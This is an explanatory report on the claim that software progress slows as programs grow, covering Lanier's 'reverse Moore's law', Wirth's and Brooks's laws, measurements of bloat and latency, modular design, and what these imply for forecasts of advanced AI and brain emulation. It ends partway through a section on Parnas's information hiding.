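# The "inverse Moore's law" of software: whether progress slows as programs grow, and what follows for brain emulation and advanced AI

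## What the claim says, and the argument built on it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, at little extra cost. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the count had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. The law describes one industry's record and is not a law of physics, but it held up well for some fifty years. Doubling every two years multiplies the count by about a thousand in twenty years.

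The "inverse Moore's law" of software (some writers prefer "reverse") is the claim that software gets worse, or at least advances more slowly, as hardware improves and programs grow. Critics have used it mostly against forecasts that extrapolate the growth of computing power to the date when a machine could think, or could run a working copy of a particular human brain. They reply that the hardware may well arrive on time, but nobody will have a program to run on it.

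### Lanier's essay

This section starts with the version of the claim made by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer. His essay *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) attacked six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers, published the essay in September 2000. *Wired* magazine ran it that December with the subtitle "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines" (Emergent Epistemology Salon, *Cybernetic Totalism*, 2008).

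Lanier named as his opponents the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. As he described their view, computers were improving so quickly that they would soon overwhelm people and remake the physical world, perhaps around 2020. Much of the essay is philosophy, about whether people are only patterns of information and how much of culture Darwin's theory can explain. In the part about software, Lanier thought his opponents had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones. He asked readers to judge that point separately from the rest, which is possible because a person who is sure that the mind is a computation may still doubt that anyone will manage to write the program.

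According to Lanier, Kurzweil and the others assumed that Moore's law would speed up improvements in the quality of information systems as well as growth in their quantity. He answered that, if anything, there was a "reverse Moore's Law". As processors get faster and memory cheaper, he wrote, "software becomes correspondingly slower and more bloated, using up all available resources". He admitted that he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition and machine translation had improved and programmers were learning to run larger databases and networks. But he thought the core techniques had not kept up with the hardware.

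Lanier gave several reasons. Many algorithms need much more than twice the work when the problem doubles in size, so growing amounts of data can cancel the gains from a faster processor (his example was a file index that took longer to build on his newer laptop). The parts of a computer improve at different rates, and the slow ones hold up the fast ones. Software is also brittle, by which he meant that it tends to fail outright when something is slightly wrong, where a physical thing might only bend. New code therefore has to fit old code exactly. The larger a program gets, the more of it is likely to be legacy code, meaning old code that new code must still work with, and the more labour goes into fixing small incompatibilities between pieces that different people wrote at different times. Programmers in a hurry make this worse, since planning for the next programmer is slow and expensive.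 Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome these problems without new ideas, though he left open whether they are intrinsic to software.

The essay contains no measurements. Its evidence is the laptop, the impression that computers had become slower to respond to a keypress, and the fact that UNIX, an operating system Lanier had hated in the 1970s, was the great hope of 2000 as Linux. It also includes a joke in which a Windows crash stops superintelligent robots just as they are about to consume humanity. Harvey Blume, who reviewed the essay for The American Prospect, thought Lanier's tongue was "only somewhat in cheek". That seems right, since Lanier meant the pattern more seriously than the word "law".

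Lanier restated the claim several times over the next few years, and it changed. That November, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) said only that faster computers do not directly imply an exponentially improving computer science, which is hard to deny. In *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, Lanier (2001) went further and said that software had arguably moved backwards. He also suggested that the complexity of a thing's interface to its surroundings was a better dividing line than hardware against software, with Moore's law applying to things with simple interfaces and failing for those with complicated ones. By 2003, when *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality of Cats and Apples* appeared, Lanier had dropped slow programs from his complaint, which was now about "giant software projects", whose expense, delays and failure rate he said were all rising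 steeply in "a macabre parody of Moore's Law".

### One name, several claims

No single person seems to have coined "inverse Moore's law", and people use it loosely. Blume wrote of "Moore's Law in reverse". *Jaron Lanier*, Eric Nehrlich's 2004 notes on a talk, reports that Lanier called software "the anti-Moore's Law" and showed graphs on which software was taking longer to develop, running more slowly and becoming harder to manage. Those are three separate complaints, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. FAUN.dev's newsletter *When Moore Met Eroom* applies Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) to software and calls it "the inverse of Moore's Law", though the name comes from drug research, where it describes falling productivity. Older, related ideas include Wirth's law, the adage that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up.

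At least four different claims travel under the name.

The first concerns *running speed*, how fast a program does a given job on given hardware. Here the claim is that newer programs need more computation for the same work. The usual explanation is *bloat*, growth in a program's size and use of computing resources without a matching gain in what it does.

The *cost of size* is how the human effort needed to add to a program changes as the program grows. The claim is that each addition takes more effort than the last.

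*Programmer productivity* is the amount of useful software that a given amount of human work produces. A critic need only claim that it rises too slowly to keep pace with what people want to build, not that it falls.

Finally, *algorithmic progress* is the fall in the computation needed for a fixed result when someone finds a better method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "AI software progress" in roughly this sense, and gives the example of the field's move from one neural network design to a better one. The pessimistic claim is that such discoveries come less and less often.

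These can change in different directions. A hypothetical but realistic example is a word processor that a company has sold since the mid-1990s. The current version takes longer to open than the first one did, on a far more powerful machine, so running speed has got worse. A change to the page layout that two people once made in a month now takes ten people a year, because thirty years of old documents must still open correctly, so the program's size has become a greater burden. Yet programmer productivity has risen greatly, since a student with modern tools can write a rough equal of the original program in a few weeks, where it once took a team years. Dictation, which was hopeless in the first version, now works, partly because researchers found better methods of recognising speech. People could therefore reach opposite conclusions about progress depending on whether they timed the start-up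 or tried the dictation.

Published claims about the pace of software progress can differ because they measure different things. *Gates's Law*, a dictionary entry for a programmers' joke at Microsoft's expense, gives the rule that "the speed of software halves every 18 months". *Yannis's Law* proposes that programmer productivity doubles every six years. Its author was tired of hearing about a "software crisis" and felt sure he could redo a competent programmer's work from fifteen years earlier in a small fraction of the time. *Does Moore's Law Suddenly Matter Less?* reports a New York Times post titled "Software Progress Beats Moore's Law". All three claims could be true, because the first is about the speed of finished programs, the second is about the labour of writing them, and the third, on the algorithmic reading, is about methods.

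Lanier's own complaint about word processors fits none of the four. Cave's *Artificial Stupidity* describes Lanier's anger at Microsoft Word, which kept capitalising the last letter when he typed "tele-i", his abbreviation for a project called tele-immersion. He was objecting to what the designers chose to build. A fast, cheap and ingenious program could have the same fault, and fixing it would not bring anyone closer to a thinking machine.

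### The argument

Lanier never set out his case in numbered steps, but it has a definite structure, which applies to any project that seems to need a very complex program. This report considers two such projects, advanced AI and whole brain emulation. A whole brain emulation is a computer model, built from a detailed scan of a particular brain, that should behave as that brain does.

1. The project needs a program far more complex than any that people have yet built.
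2. The cost of adding to a program rises steeply with the program's size.
3. Programmer productivity and algorithms do not improve fast enough to offset that rise.
4. Faster hardware cannot replace the missing software.

Therefore the project comes much later than hardware trends suggest, or never.

Lanier supported the first premise by observing that if computers are to design their own successors, someone must first write the software that starts the process, and in his view humans had given no sign of being able to. The premise is about what people have to write, so the size of the finished program is not enough to judge it. A program can be enormous when it runs and still contain little that a programmer typed, if most of it comes from a scan or from training on data.

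The second premise, that productivity falls as software projects grow, still has defenders. *Agentic Software* (2026) attributes the decline to the connections between a program's parts. Ten components form 45 pairs that might affect each other and a hundred form 4,950, while a programmer's ability to reason about them stays about the same. The paper acknowledges that these counts are upper limits, because real programs leave most of the possible connections unused. The open question is how many they can leave unused as they grow.

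The third premise makes the argument depend on whether costs rise faster than tools improve. If the tools improve faster, rising costs delay nothing, so someone who accepts the second premise can still agree with the forecasters if they expect enough from better programming languages or machines that write code. The premise also covers two different kinds of improvement. Higher productivity lets people write the large program sooner, whereas a better algorithm may let them use a smaller program or a weaker computer.

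The fourth step may fail even though a fast computer does nothing without software. If a modest program can turn more computation into more ability, hardware does replace written software, at least in part, and the argument fails here even if everything Lanier said about large programs is correct. Lanier considered the possibility that someone might write a neural network (a program that adjusts itself in response to data) on top of an ordinary operating system, then wait for Moore's law to make it so large and fast that it could rewrite the system beneath it. He replied that in every known example a layer that changes quickly cannot change very much. He compared this to germs, which adapt to a new drug quickly but would take ages to evolve into owls. The argument depends heavily on this reply, which is an analogy plus a generalisation from the software of 2000. Kurzweil contested the whole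 case in a reply the following July, *One Half of an Argument* (2001).

The point about running speed is well known, but it affects only the fourth premise. If programs slow down as fast as machines speed up, the forecaster also loses some of the hardware gains. The rest of the argument does not depend on this.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, later made a similar case against Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs his argument, which starts from the premise that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software must then come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way to duplicate brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. But Allen attributes the slowdown to science. In passages quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, he described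 a "complexity brake", in which researchers need more specialised knowledge the deeper they go into a natural system. That could be true even if large programs were easy to write, so evidence about the cost of code has little bearing on it.

### What a literal inverse would look like

Under Moore's law, each two-year period adds as many transistors to a chip as all the earlier periods together. Under a literal inverse, yearly progress would halve at a fixed interval. Suppose that interval is also two years, and software improves by 100 units in the first year. It improves by about 71 in the second year, 50 in the third, 25 in the fifth and 3 in the eleventh. The gains never quite stop, but their total over all future time is about 341 units. So a literal inverse implies a ceiling, and in this example software would reach more than nine tenths of it within a decade.

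Software can improve slowly without its progress slowing down. *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) sets the six-year doubling of productivity beside another half-serious rule. Proebsting's law, as usually stated, is that advances in compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) double computing power every 18 years. That is about 4 per cent growth a year, compared with 12 per cent for a six-year doubling and 41 per cent for Moore's law, taken as a two-year doubling. At either of the slower rates, software falls further behind hardware each year, but its yearly gains still grow.

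Gates's law is harsher than a literal inverse of Moore's law, because the speed of software itself halves, not just the yearly gain. If hardware doubled in speed on the same schedule, users would notice no change from year to year, and after fifteen years a program would need 1,024 times as much computation to do the same job. *Parallel Architecture Hardware and General Purpose Operating System Co-design* (2018) calls the same rule May's law and accepts it as true in practice, though it says nobody has proven it quantitatively.

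The extra effort that larger programs require does not give a literal inverse of Moore's law either, at least in its ordinary forms, because it depends on size rather than time. Suppose the total effort behind a program grows with the square of its size, and a fixed number of programmers work on it. The program's size then grows as the square root of the time they have spent. Their yearly progress halves between year 1 and year 4, again by year 16, and again by year 64, so the halvings get further apart and the program can keep growing without limit. For a fixed team's progress to halve at regular intervals, the effort required would have to approach infinity at some finite size, which the program could never reach.

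Lanier did at times assert a limit of that kind. *Phenotropic Programming?* (Lewis, 2018) quotes him as saying in 2002 that software had already reached its "complexity ceiling" because engineers must analyse and manage all of it themselves. Sky Lemon's *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development* quotes an interview in which he said that, unless people found a different way of creating software, nobody would write programs of more than about 10 million lines, however fast processors became. The argument needs either such a ceiling or a project so large that no one would ever pay for it to conclude "never", but it can conclude "much later" if costs merely rise faster than the tools improve.

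## Programs that run slower on faster machines

Well before Lanier's essay, people were complaining that software wastes faster hardware. In 1991 the computer scientist Martin Reiser wrote that software "manages to outgrow hardware in size and sluggishness" when introducing his guide to Oberon, a small operating system that Niklaus Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht had built at ETH Zurich. Wirth (1995) repeated the idea in the article *A Plea for Lean Software* and credited Reiser, but it became known as Wirth's law.

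Wirth offered the law with "a touch of humor" and remarked that such rules are "neither provable nor refutable". His evidence was about how much memory programs used. Around 1970 a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of storage, and by 1995 editors needed about a hundred times as much, though in his view they still did the same simple job. He reported that Intel's processors became 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, but he did not time any programs.

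Wirth thought people put up with the growth of software because hardware was improving fast enough to run it and because customers had trouble telling essential features from those that are merely nice to have. He blamed the growth itself on vendors who add almost any feature that users request, designs that give every customer all the features, and above all time pressure. He offered Oberon as proof that software could be smaller. Two people wrote it within three years, and its core took up less than 200 kilobytes, including an editor and a compiler. But the basic system showed its users only text, with no icons or pictures, so it was small partly because it left out things that many customers liked.

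Most related sayings are quips. "What Andy giveth, Bill taketh away" was a joke at computing conferences in the 1990s about Andy Grove, who ran Intel, and Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft. May's law, named after the computer scientist David May, is the same rule as Gates's law. *Parallel Architecture Hardware and General Purpose Operating System Co-design* supports it only with rough comparisons, such as an Apple II that started in about half a second and a modern workstation that may need half a minute.

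In a 1997 keynote summarised in Coding Horror's *Software*, Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that "software is a gas" because it expands to fill its container. His slides, reproduced in Larus's *Spending Moore's Dividend* (2008), put the growth of Windows NT's code at 34 per cent a year, doubling every 866 days, and that of web browsers' code at 221 per cent a year, doubling every 216 days. The Register (1998) reported that NT grew at about the same rate as the amount of memory a dollar could buy.

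Those are counts of code, however, and a larger program is not necessarily slower, since much of its code may rarely run. The browser growth rate also could not last, because at 221 per cent a year a browser with a million lines would have more than 100 billion after ten years. Myhrvold expected something like this slowdown. His second law was that software grows quickly at first and then only as fast as the hardware allows.

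Larus, who worked at Microsoft Research, checked the gas theory against the company's own products. The theory held for the hardware that Windows needed, but not for the amount of code. The number of lines in Windows soon fell far behind Moore's law, while the minimum specifications that Microsoft recommended for each version rose at about the same rate as the number of transistors on a chip, with disk space rising faster.

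It has held less well since. Microsoft's stated minimum rose from a 25 MHz processor and 4 megabytes of memory for Windows 95 to 800 MHz and 512 megabytes for Vista in 2006. Over the next fifteen years, the memory requirement rose only eightfold, to 4 gigabytes for Windows 11, and the clock speed barely changed. Single-processor speeds had stopped rising rapidly around 2004. This is weak evidence, because a stated minimum is partly a marketing decision, but it is what one would expect if programs grow because better hardware allows it. If software tended to get slower regardless of hardware, the requirements should have kept climbing.

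### Bigger jobs or worse code

Lanier's laptop took about an hour to index his files in 1990, and the much better laptop that replaced it by 2000 had to run overnight to do the same job. Lanier did not say how many files he had, so suppose the number of items to index grew from a million to a hundred million and the processor also became 100 times as fast.

Building an index is mostly sorting, and good sorting methods take time proportional to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of items. If *n* grows from a million to 100 million, its base-10 logarithm rises from 6 to 8, so the work grows by a factor of 100 × (8/6), or about 133. On a processor 100 times as fast, a job that used to take an hour then takes an hour and twenty minutes. A clumsier method that compares every item with every other takes time proportional to *n* squared, so its work grows 10,000-fold and a one-hour job takes 100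 hours on the faster processor.

Neither answer is "overnight", but the program also has to read the files from the disk. If reading took up most of the original hour and the new disk delivers data only 10 times as fast, reading 100 times as much data takes about 10 hours, or overnight. This is probably close to what happened, since Lanier noted that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks.

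In all of these cases the code is the same on both laptops. Given the original million items, the second laptop would finish in about six minutes even with the slow disk. So the job took longer because Lanier had more files, not because running speed got worse.

He was right that faster processors help less than people expect when a method scales badly. With the *n*-squared method, a processor 100 times as fast can handle a job only ten times as large in the same time. This is an obstacle for a project whose data grow along with the hardware, unless somebody finds a better algorithm. It matters less for a project of fixed size, such as a model of one brain, because the number of cells to model stays the same as hardware improves.

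### What people have measured

The most direct test of Wirth's law is to run the same job with an old program on an old machine and a new program on a new machine. Randall Kennedy of InfoWorld did this in 2008 with a test script called OfficeBench. He reported that Microsoft Office 2007 on a 2007 computer did the job at half the speed of Office 2000 on a 2000 computer. If that is right, seven years of hardware progress did not make up for the slowdown in the software. Larus was wary of the result because too little was known about the benchmark and the machines to interpret it properly or repeat it.

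In *Keyboard latency*, Dan Luu, a former Google and Microsoft engineer, explains that he shared Lanier's impression that computers had become slower to respond to a keypress, but did not trust it. So he used a camera that takes 240 frames a second to measure the delay between pressing a key and seeing the character appear (Willison 2017). The quickest to respond was an Apple IIe from 1983, at 30 milliseconds, while a Commodore PET from 1977 took 60 (danluu 2017). Luu's 2016 ThinkPad laptop took 150 milliseconds, according to PC Gamer's *The latency problem*, though its processor ran at more than a thousand times the clock speed of the Apple's.

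The trend is uneven. The slow end of the table, which The Mac Observer reprinted, includes a desktop PC from 2017 at 200 milliseconds but also a Symbolics workstation from 1986 at 300. Much of the delay has causes other than bloated programs. One PC that Luu tested took 80 milliseconds with its screen refreshing 60 times a second and 50 milliseconds at 165 times a second. The faster refresh alone saved 30 milliseconds, as much as the Apple IIe's whole delay. Keyboards also add delay. In a passage that *Computer Latency* (2018) quotes, Luu notes that modern keyboards commonly check their keys 100 to 200 times a second, while the Apple IIe did so 556 times. He also blames passing data between processes. Software does cause that delay, but passing data this way also allows a computer to run many programs at once.

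So Lanier's impression was right, at least for the best of the old machines. But response time is a poor measure of how much work a computer can do. The ThinkPad is slow to display a letter, but it could do in a second what would take the Apple most of an hour.

Compilers can speed up a program without any effort from the person who wrote it, but they improve slowly. The computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double a program's speed every 18 years. He assumed that a compiler's optimisations make a program about four times as fast, which is two doublings, and that researchers had worked on them for 36 years. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran standard benchmark programs with the optimisations off and compared the scores with the manufacturer's best. The average gain was 3.3-fold for ordinary programs and 8.1-fold for scientific ones. Spread over the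 45 years since 1955, that is roughly 3 to 5 per cent a year, compared with the 60 per cent a year that Scott assumed for hardware. The test slightly understates compilers' progress, because even with optimisation off they use some techniques that the earliest ones lacked.

*On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a later test with the same title, compared the 2010 and 2020 versions of the LLVM compiler. The newer version took about twice as long to compile with optimisation on, and its code ran 10 to 20 per cent faster, whereas Proebsting's law predicts about 50 per cent. The test took an evening and used code that its programmer had already tuned carefully, which left less for a compiler to improve. Both tests suggest that better compilers will not make up for wasteful code, but neither suggests that programs are getting slower.

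### The same multiplication, nine ways

In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that as chips stop shrinking, more of the gains in speed will have to come from better software, algorithms and hardware design. Their example, multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers), is the best illustration of how much speed programmers leave unused. Schardl, a co-author of that paper, gives timings in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023) from the version that MIT teaches, in which each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns.

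| Version | What changes | Seconds | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | A simple program in a convenient language | 21,042 | |
| Java | A language that a compiler translates as the program runs | 2,387 | 8.8 times |
| C | A language that a compiler translates beforehand | 1,156 | 2.1 times |
| Reordered loops | The program reads memory in the order in which it is laid out | 178 | 6.5 times |
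| Optimisation on | The programmer asks the compiler for faster code | 55 | 3.3 times |
| Parallel loops | Many processor cores share the work | 3.04 | 18 times |
| Divide and conquer | The program works on blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory | 1.30 | 2.3 times |
| Automatic vector code | The compiler uses instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.70 | 1.9 times |
| Manual vector code | The programmer picks those instructions | 0.39 | 1.8 times |

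The running time falls from nearly six hours to less than half a second, a speedup of about 53,000 times. Every version does the same 137 billion or so additions and multiplications, so none of the speedup comes from a cleverer formula. Changing the language makes the program 18 times faster. Reordering the loops and turning on the compiler's optimisations make it another 21 times faster. The remaining factor of nearly 140 comes from using parts of the chip that the simple program never uses. Even the last version reached 42 per cent of the processor's theoretical peak.

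This is close to the most favorable example anyone could choose. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) points out that Python is completely unsuited to the task, so the gains look exaggerated. The job is also just three nested loops that do the same thing billions of times, whereas a word processor does thousands of different things a few times each. The abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* itself warns that such gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

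In practice few people wait six hours, because somebody else has already written fast code for the job. Intel sells chips along with a library of ready-made mathematical routines, and the library's matrix multiplication took 0.41 seconds in Schardl's comparison. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a similar test in Python on smaller matrices, where hand-written loops took over two minutes and a single library call took 40 milliseconds. A programmer can write in a slow language and still get fast results, as long as a library covers the slow part.

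### Whether bloat limits what people can build

Most bloat comes from using more machine time to save programmer time. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, calls performance "the currency of computing", which programmers exchange for other things they want, such as reliability or code that is easy to maintain. Larus tried to trace how the added performance was used. He wrote the same trivial program in C and in C#, a newer and safer language, and the C# version needed about five times as much memory. In return, the C# programmer gets a system that makes programming faster and less error-prone. Some of the added performance also went to things that users can see. The first IBM PC kept a screenful of text in 4 kilobytes, while a full-colour screen in 2008 took more than a thousand times as much, even to show the same text. Larus admitted that nobody had systematically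 measured how much went to each use.

Some of the waste brings very little benefit. ds9a.nl's *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024), written in Wirth's memory, criticises 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs and simple products that import 1,600 pieces of other people's code. But importing code still saves the programmer labour, even if it makes the software less secure for everybody else.

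If bloat is a trade, the slow programs that Wirth and Lanier complained about are poor evidence of a limit on what software can be built. A program that wastes nine tenths of the machine's time could run ten times as fast if someone fixed it, but usually nobody does, because it is already fast enough. A constant amount of waste also sets a project back by only a fixed number of years of hardware progress. To cancel that progress altogether, the waste would have to keep doubling, as in Gates's law, and the Windows requirements since 2006 suggest that it does not.

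Critics can reply that the reserve of speed is useful only if programmers have time to recover it. An office program can waste most of a computer's speed, but a project that needs all the hardware in existence cannot, so its programmers have to spend time making the code efficient. Larus describes scientific computing and video games as fields where talented people put tremendous effort into getting the last bit of performance out of difficult machines. They may also have to repeat this work. He cites Kathy Yelick, who studies programming languages for supercomputers, as observing that each tenfold increase in the number of processors had required a major redesign and rewriting of parallel programs.

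Schardl's lecture gives a small example. The divide-and-conquer version took 1.30 seconds on the older machine and 1.09 seconds on a newer one with about five and a half times the theoretical peak speed. The compiler's automatic vector code reduced that only to 0.82 seconds. Almost all of the benefit of the new hardware depended on a programmer rewriting the core of the calculation by hand, which reduced the time to 0.05 seconds.

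I think the reply is correct, but how much it matters depends on where a program spends its time. If nearly all the computation happens in a few hundred lines, as in matrix multiplication, a few specialists can tune those lines for each new machine and leave the rest of the program inefficient. If the computation is spread over millions of lines written by hundreds of people, nobody can do that. Larus notes that in large systems it is hard to understand or improve the speed of one developer's part in isolation. The shortage is then of people who can safely change a very large program, rather than of machine time.

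## Why a larger program is harder to change, and whether design can prevent it

Adding a feature to a large program often takes little typing. Most of the work is finding out what else the new code will affect and making sure that none of it breaks. The second premise of the argument is that this work rises steeply with the program's size. Several mechanisms add to this work as a program grows, and designers can do a lot to limit some of them.

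### What makes a change expensive

Suppose an online shop's program calculates prices in one part and handles refunds in another. A programmer who adds discounts has to decide whether a refund should return the full price or the price the customer paid. If the shop later adds tax, loyalty points and gift cards, the programmer has to check any new pricing rule against each of those too. A program with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts. If every pair mattered, adding the tenth part would take 9 checks and adding the hundredth would take 99, and the effort behind the whole program would grow with roughly the square of its size.

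The formula also applies to the people who write the program, as Frederick Brooks explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1974). Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, a very large IBM operating system of the 1960s. Four people who must all coordinate with one another need six times as much pairwise communication as two. Newcomers also need training. In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do a job, but the first month's work takes them two. Their manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. At the end of the third month, the project is as late as it would have been without the newcomers. This is the reasoning behind Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

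On OS/360, keeping everyone informed became a large job. Each programmer had a workbook of all the project's documents, and within six months it was about five feet thick. Changes averaged about 150 pages a day, and somebody had to file them by hand in each of about a hundred copies.

Brooks also reports figures from Joel Aron, an IBM manager who studied nine large systems. A programmer produced about 10,000 instructions a year on systems with very few interactions, 5,000 on systems with some and 1,500 on systems with many. All nine systems were large, so size alone is unlikely to explain the nearly sevenfold difference. But the systems with the most interactions may also have been the hardest kind to write, and Brooks could not separate cause from effect in similar figures from Bell Labs.

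Old code and old files restrict what new code can do. Microsoft Excel treats 29 February 1900 as a real date, although 1900 was not a leap year. Microsoft copied this mistake from Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet when Excel appeared, so that people could move their files to Excel. Correcting it today would shift most of the dates in existing spreadsheets by a day. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, calls this problem conformity and notes that redesigning the software alone cannot remove it, because the complexity comes from the other things the software has to fit. Success tends to make the problem worse, because people try a useful program on jobs its designers never considered and keep it after the machine it was written for has gone.

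Software is brittle, so a tiny mistake can do a lot of damage. If a bank charges a fee on balances below £100 and a programmer types "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", every customer with exactly £100 is wrongly charged, and the program doesn't crash to alert anyone. Dittmer, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating the challenges in creating complex data systems*, consider it lucky when a typo stops the program. They add that even a small data-analysis system may use dozens or hundreds of pieces of outside code, and a minor change in one of them can make the whole system fail, perhaps silently.

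Fixing a defect can also introduce another. Brooks put the chance of this at 20 to 50 per cent, though he gave no data for that range. The person doing the repair is often a junior programmer who did not write the code, and a fault that looks local may have effects throughout the system. If the chance is *q*, each original defect takes 1/(1 − *q*) repairs on average, so a hundred defects take 125 repairs at 20 per cent and 200 at 50 per cent. This is manageable if *q* stays constant, but if *q* rises towards 1 as the program grows, the number of repairs per defect rises without limit.

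The programmer who could prevent this extra work is often not the one who has to do it. Suppose a shortcut saves its author two working days but adds two hours of work each time anyone changes that part of the program. After eight changes the time saved is gone, but by then the author may have left. Dittmer and colleagues describe this problem among academic data scientists, who mostly have temporary jobs early in their careers and get credit for papers rather than for code that a successor can read. Publishing clear code may even help a competitor get the next result first.

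### Human error or the nature of software

Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or whether the difficulty is intrinsic. He wrote that no question mattered more to the future of mankind if his opponents' forecasts had any credibility. He thought biology offered some "metaphorical support" for the idea that the difficulty is intrinsic.

Lanier suggested that if species are programs, then nature has a software crisis too. Evolution has acquired new methods, such as sex, but it has always been slow. He thought this might be because a complex organism has so many possible variations that finding new ones that work takes a long time, however quickly its parts can change.

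This is weak evidence about software. Genetic variation arises at random, whereas a programmer can read the code, work out which parts a change will affect and test the change in minutes. Programmers can also throw away a bad design and start again, which a species cannot do. But the comparison does show that a system can be hard to change even when no human has made a mistake.

AI systems that write code offer a more direct comparison. *Agentic Software* cites the EvoClaw benchmark, on which AI agents scored above 80 per cent on isolated tasks but at most 38 per cent when they had to keep developing the same program with their earlier errors still in it. Newer agents may well do better, and all of them learned from code that people wrote, so they may have picked up human habits. Still, mistakes seem to accumulate when AI agents write programs, as they do when people write them.

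Only some of the mechanisms above could be avoided. One programmer with enough time and memory would not need to communicate with others, and better management could improve the incentives. Interactions between features would remain, because somebody has to decide what happens when a customer returns discounted goods, however clever the programmers are. Excel's leap-year error falls in between, because it began as one company's mistake but everyone else now has to work around it.

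Programmers still use Brooks's distinction between *essential* complexity, which belongs to the problem, and *accidental* complexity, which comes from the available tools and methods. In a payroll program, the tax rules are essential, while keeping track of which memory cell holds which number is accidental. High-level languages, which let programmers write in terms of the problem instead of the machine, removed most of that chore. Brooks wrote that most observers credited these languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

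He then asked how much was left to gain in this way. If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental, removing that part makes programmers 1/(1 − *a*) times as productive. Removing half of the work doubles their output, but a tenfold gain is possible only if at least nine tenths of the work is accidental. Brooks doubted that the accidental share was still so high in 1986, because he thought deciding exactly what a program should do had become harder than expressing it in code. He therefore expected no single invention to bring a tenfold gain within a decade.

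The arithmetic is right, but Brooks did not measure how much of the work is accidental. The arithmetic also limits only the gain from removing accidental work. People can save essential work by doing it once and sharing the result, and Brooks thought the most radical solution available was to buy software instead of writing it. He reasoned that if *n* customers use copies of the same program, its developers are in effect *n* times as productive.

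Brooks expected software to improve step by step, with great effort, and did not think it was getting worse. In his view, "the anomaly is not that software progress is so slow" but that hardware has progressed faster than any other technology in history.

Brooks uses "essential" more broadly than Lanier uses "intrinsic". He includes the complexity that comes from conformity, the need for a program to fit other systems. He calls this complexity arbitrary and blames it on those systems having been designed by many different people. Programmers cannot remove it, but it does not follow from the nature of computation. A new program that nobody uses yet may have very little of it.

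### Counting possible interactions

*Agentic Software* argues mathematically for an intrinsic limit. Each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of components may or may not interact, so there are 2 to the power *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible patterns of interaction. Three components allow 8 patterns, four allow 64, and ten allow about 35 trillion. For a hundred components, the number has nearly 1,500 digits. The paper gives the growth rate as 2 to the power *n*², which is too high because the exponent is only about half that, but the growth is still faster than exponential. The paper bases its claim about falling productivity on this count, and says that modular design reduces the constant factor but not the growth rate.

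But this counts every way the components could have been connected, and programmers work on only one of them. Similarly, a city of a hundred thousand houses has an astronomical number of possible street plans, but a visitor needs a map only of the streets that exist.

The number of connections in the actual program matters much more. If designers limit each component to six neighbours, a program of 1,000 components has at most 3,000 connections out of 499,500 possible pairs, and a program of 10,000 components has at most 30,000. The connections then grow in proportion to the program's size rather than to its square. So modular design can change the growth rate, contrary to what the paper claims, if designers can keep the number of neighbours down as the program grows. Finding out whether they manage this requires looking at how costs have risen in real projects.

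*Stabilization Without Simplification* (Furukawa, 2026) models the effort of a change as a fixed amount, plus an amount for each part the changed part depends on, plus a random error. The formula does not include the program's total size, so if the changed parts have five dependencies on average, the average change takes as much effort in a program of 100 parts as in one of 100,000. Furukawa also shows that changes can become harder on average but more predictable, which may be why many large old systems stay manageable. The paper is purely theoretical, though, and its basic model counts only direct dependencies.

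Indirect connections between parts can matter a great deal. If each part has six neighbours and a change spreads to all of them, then to their other neighbours and so on, it can reach 936 parts in four steps. A design with few direct connections therefore helps only if most parts stop a change from spreading further.

Dittmer and colleagues recommend growing a system by one component at a time, so that there is always a working version. Each new component can then interact with at most the *n* already there, so programmers do not face roughly *n*² possible failures at once. Faults are also easier to find, because programmers can check the latest addition first. Brooks recommended the same method, and reported that his students could grow much more complex programs in four months than they could build from a complete plan. But the possible interactions over all the steps still add up to *n*(*n*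 − 1)/2, so growing a program gradually does not reduce the total unless the design also keeps most components from interacting.

### Hiding decisions that may change

Design can limit how much of a program has to be rewritten when one part changes. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas compares two ways of dividing up a program that produces an alphabetical index of lines of text. The conventional design makes each step a module, such as reading the lines, rearranging their words and sorting the results. Nearly all of these modules depend on how the text is laid out in memory, so changing the layout means changing them too. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the text and handles requests from the others, such as a request for the third word of line 12. Only that module depends on the layout, so a programmer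 can change the layout without changing the rest of the program.

Programmers call this *information hiding*. Parnas advised designers to begin by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then to have each module hide one of those decisions from the other modules. *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (2016), a commentary with the same title as Parnas's paper, quotes this advice from his conclusion.

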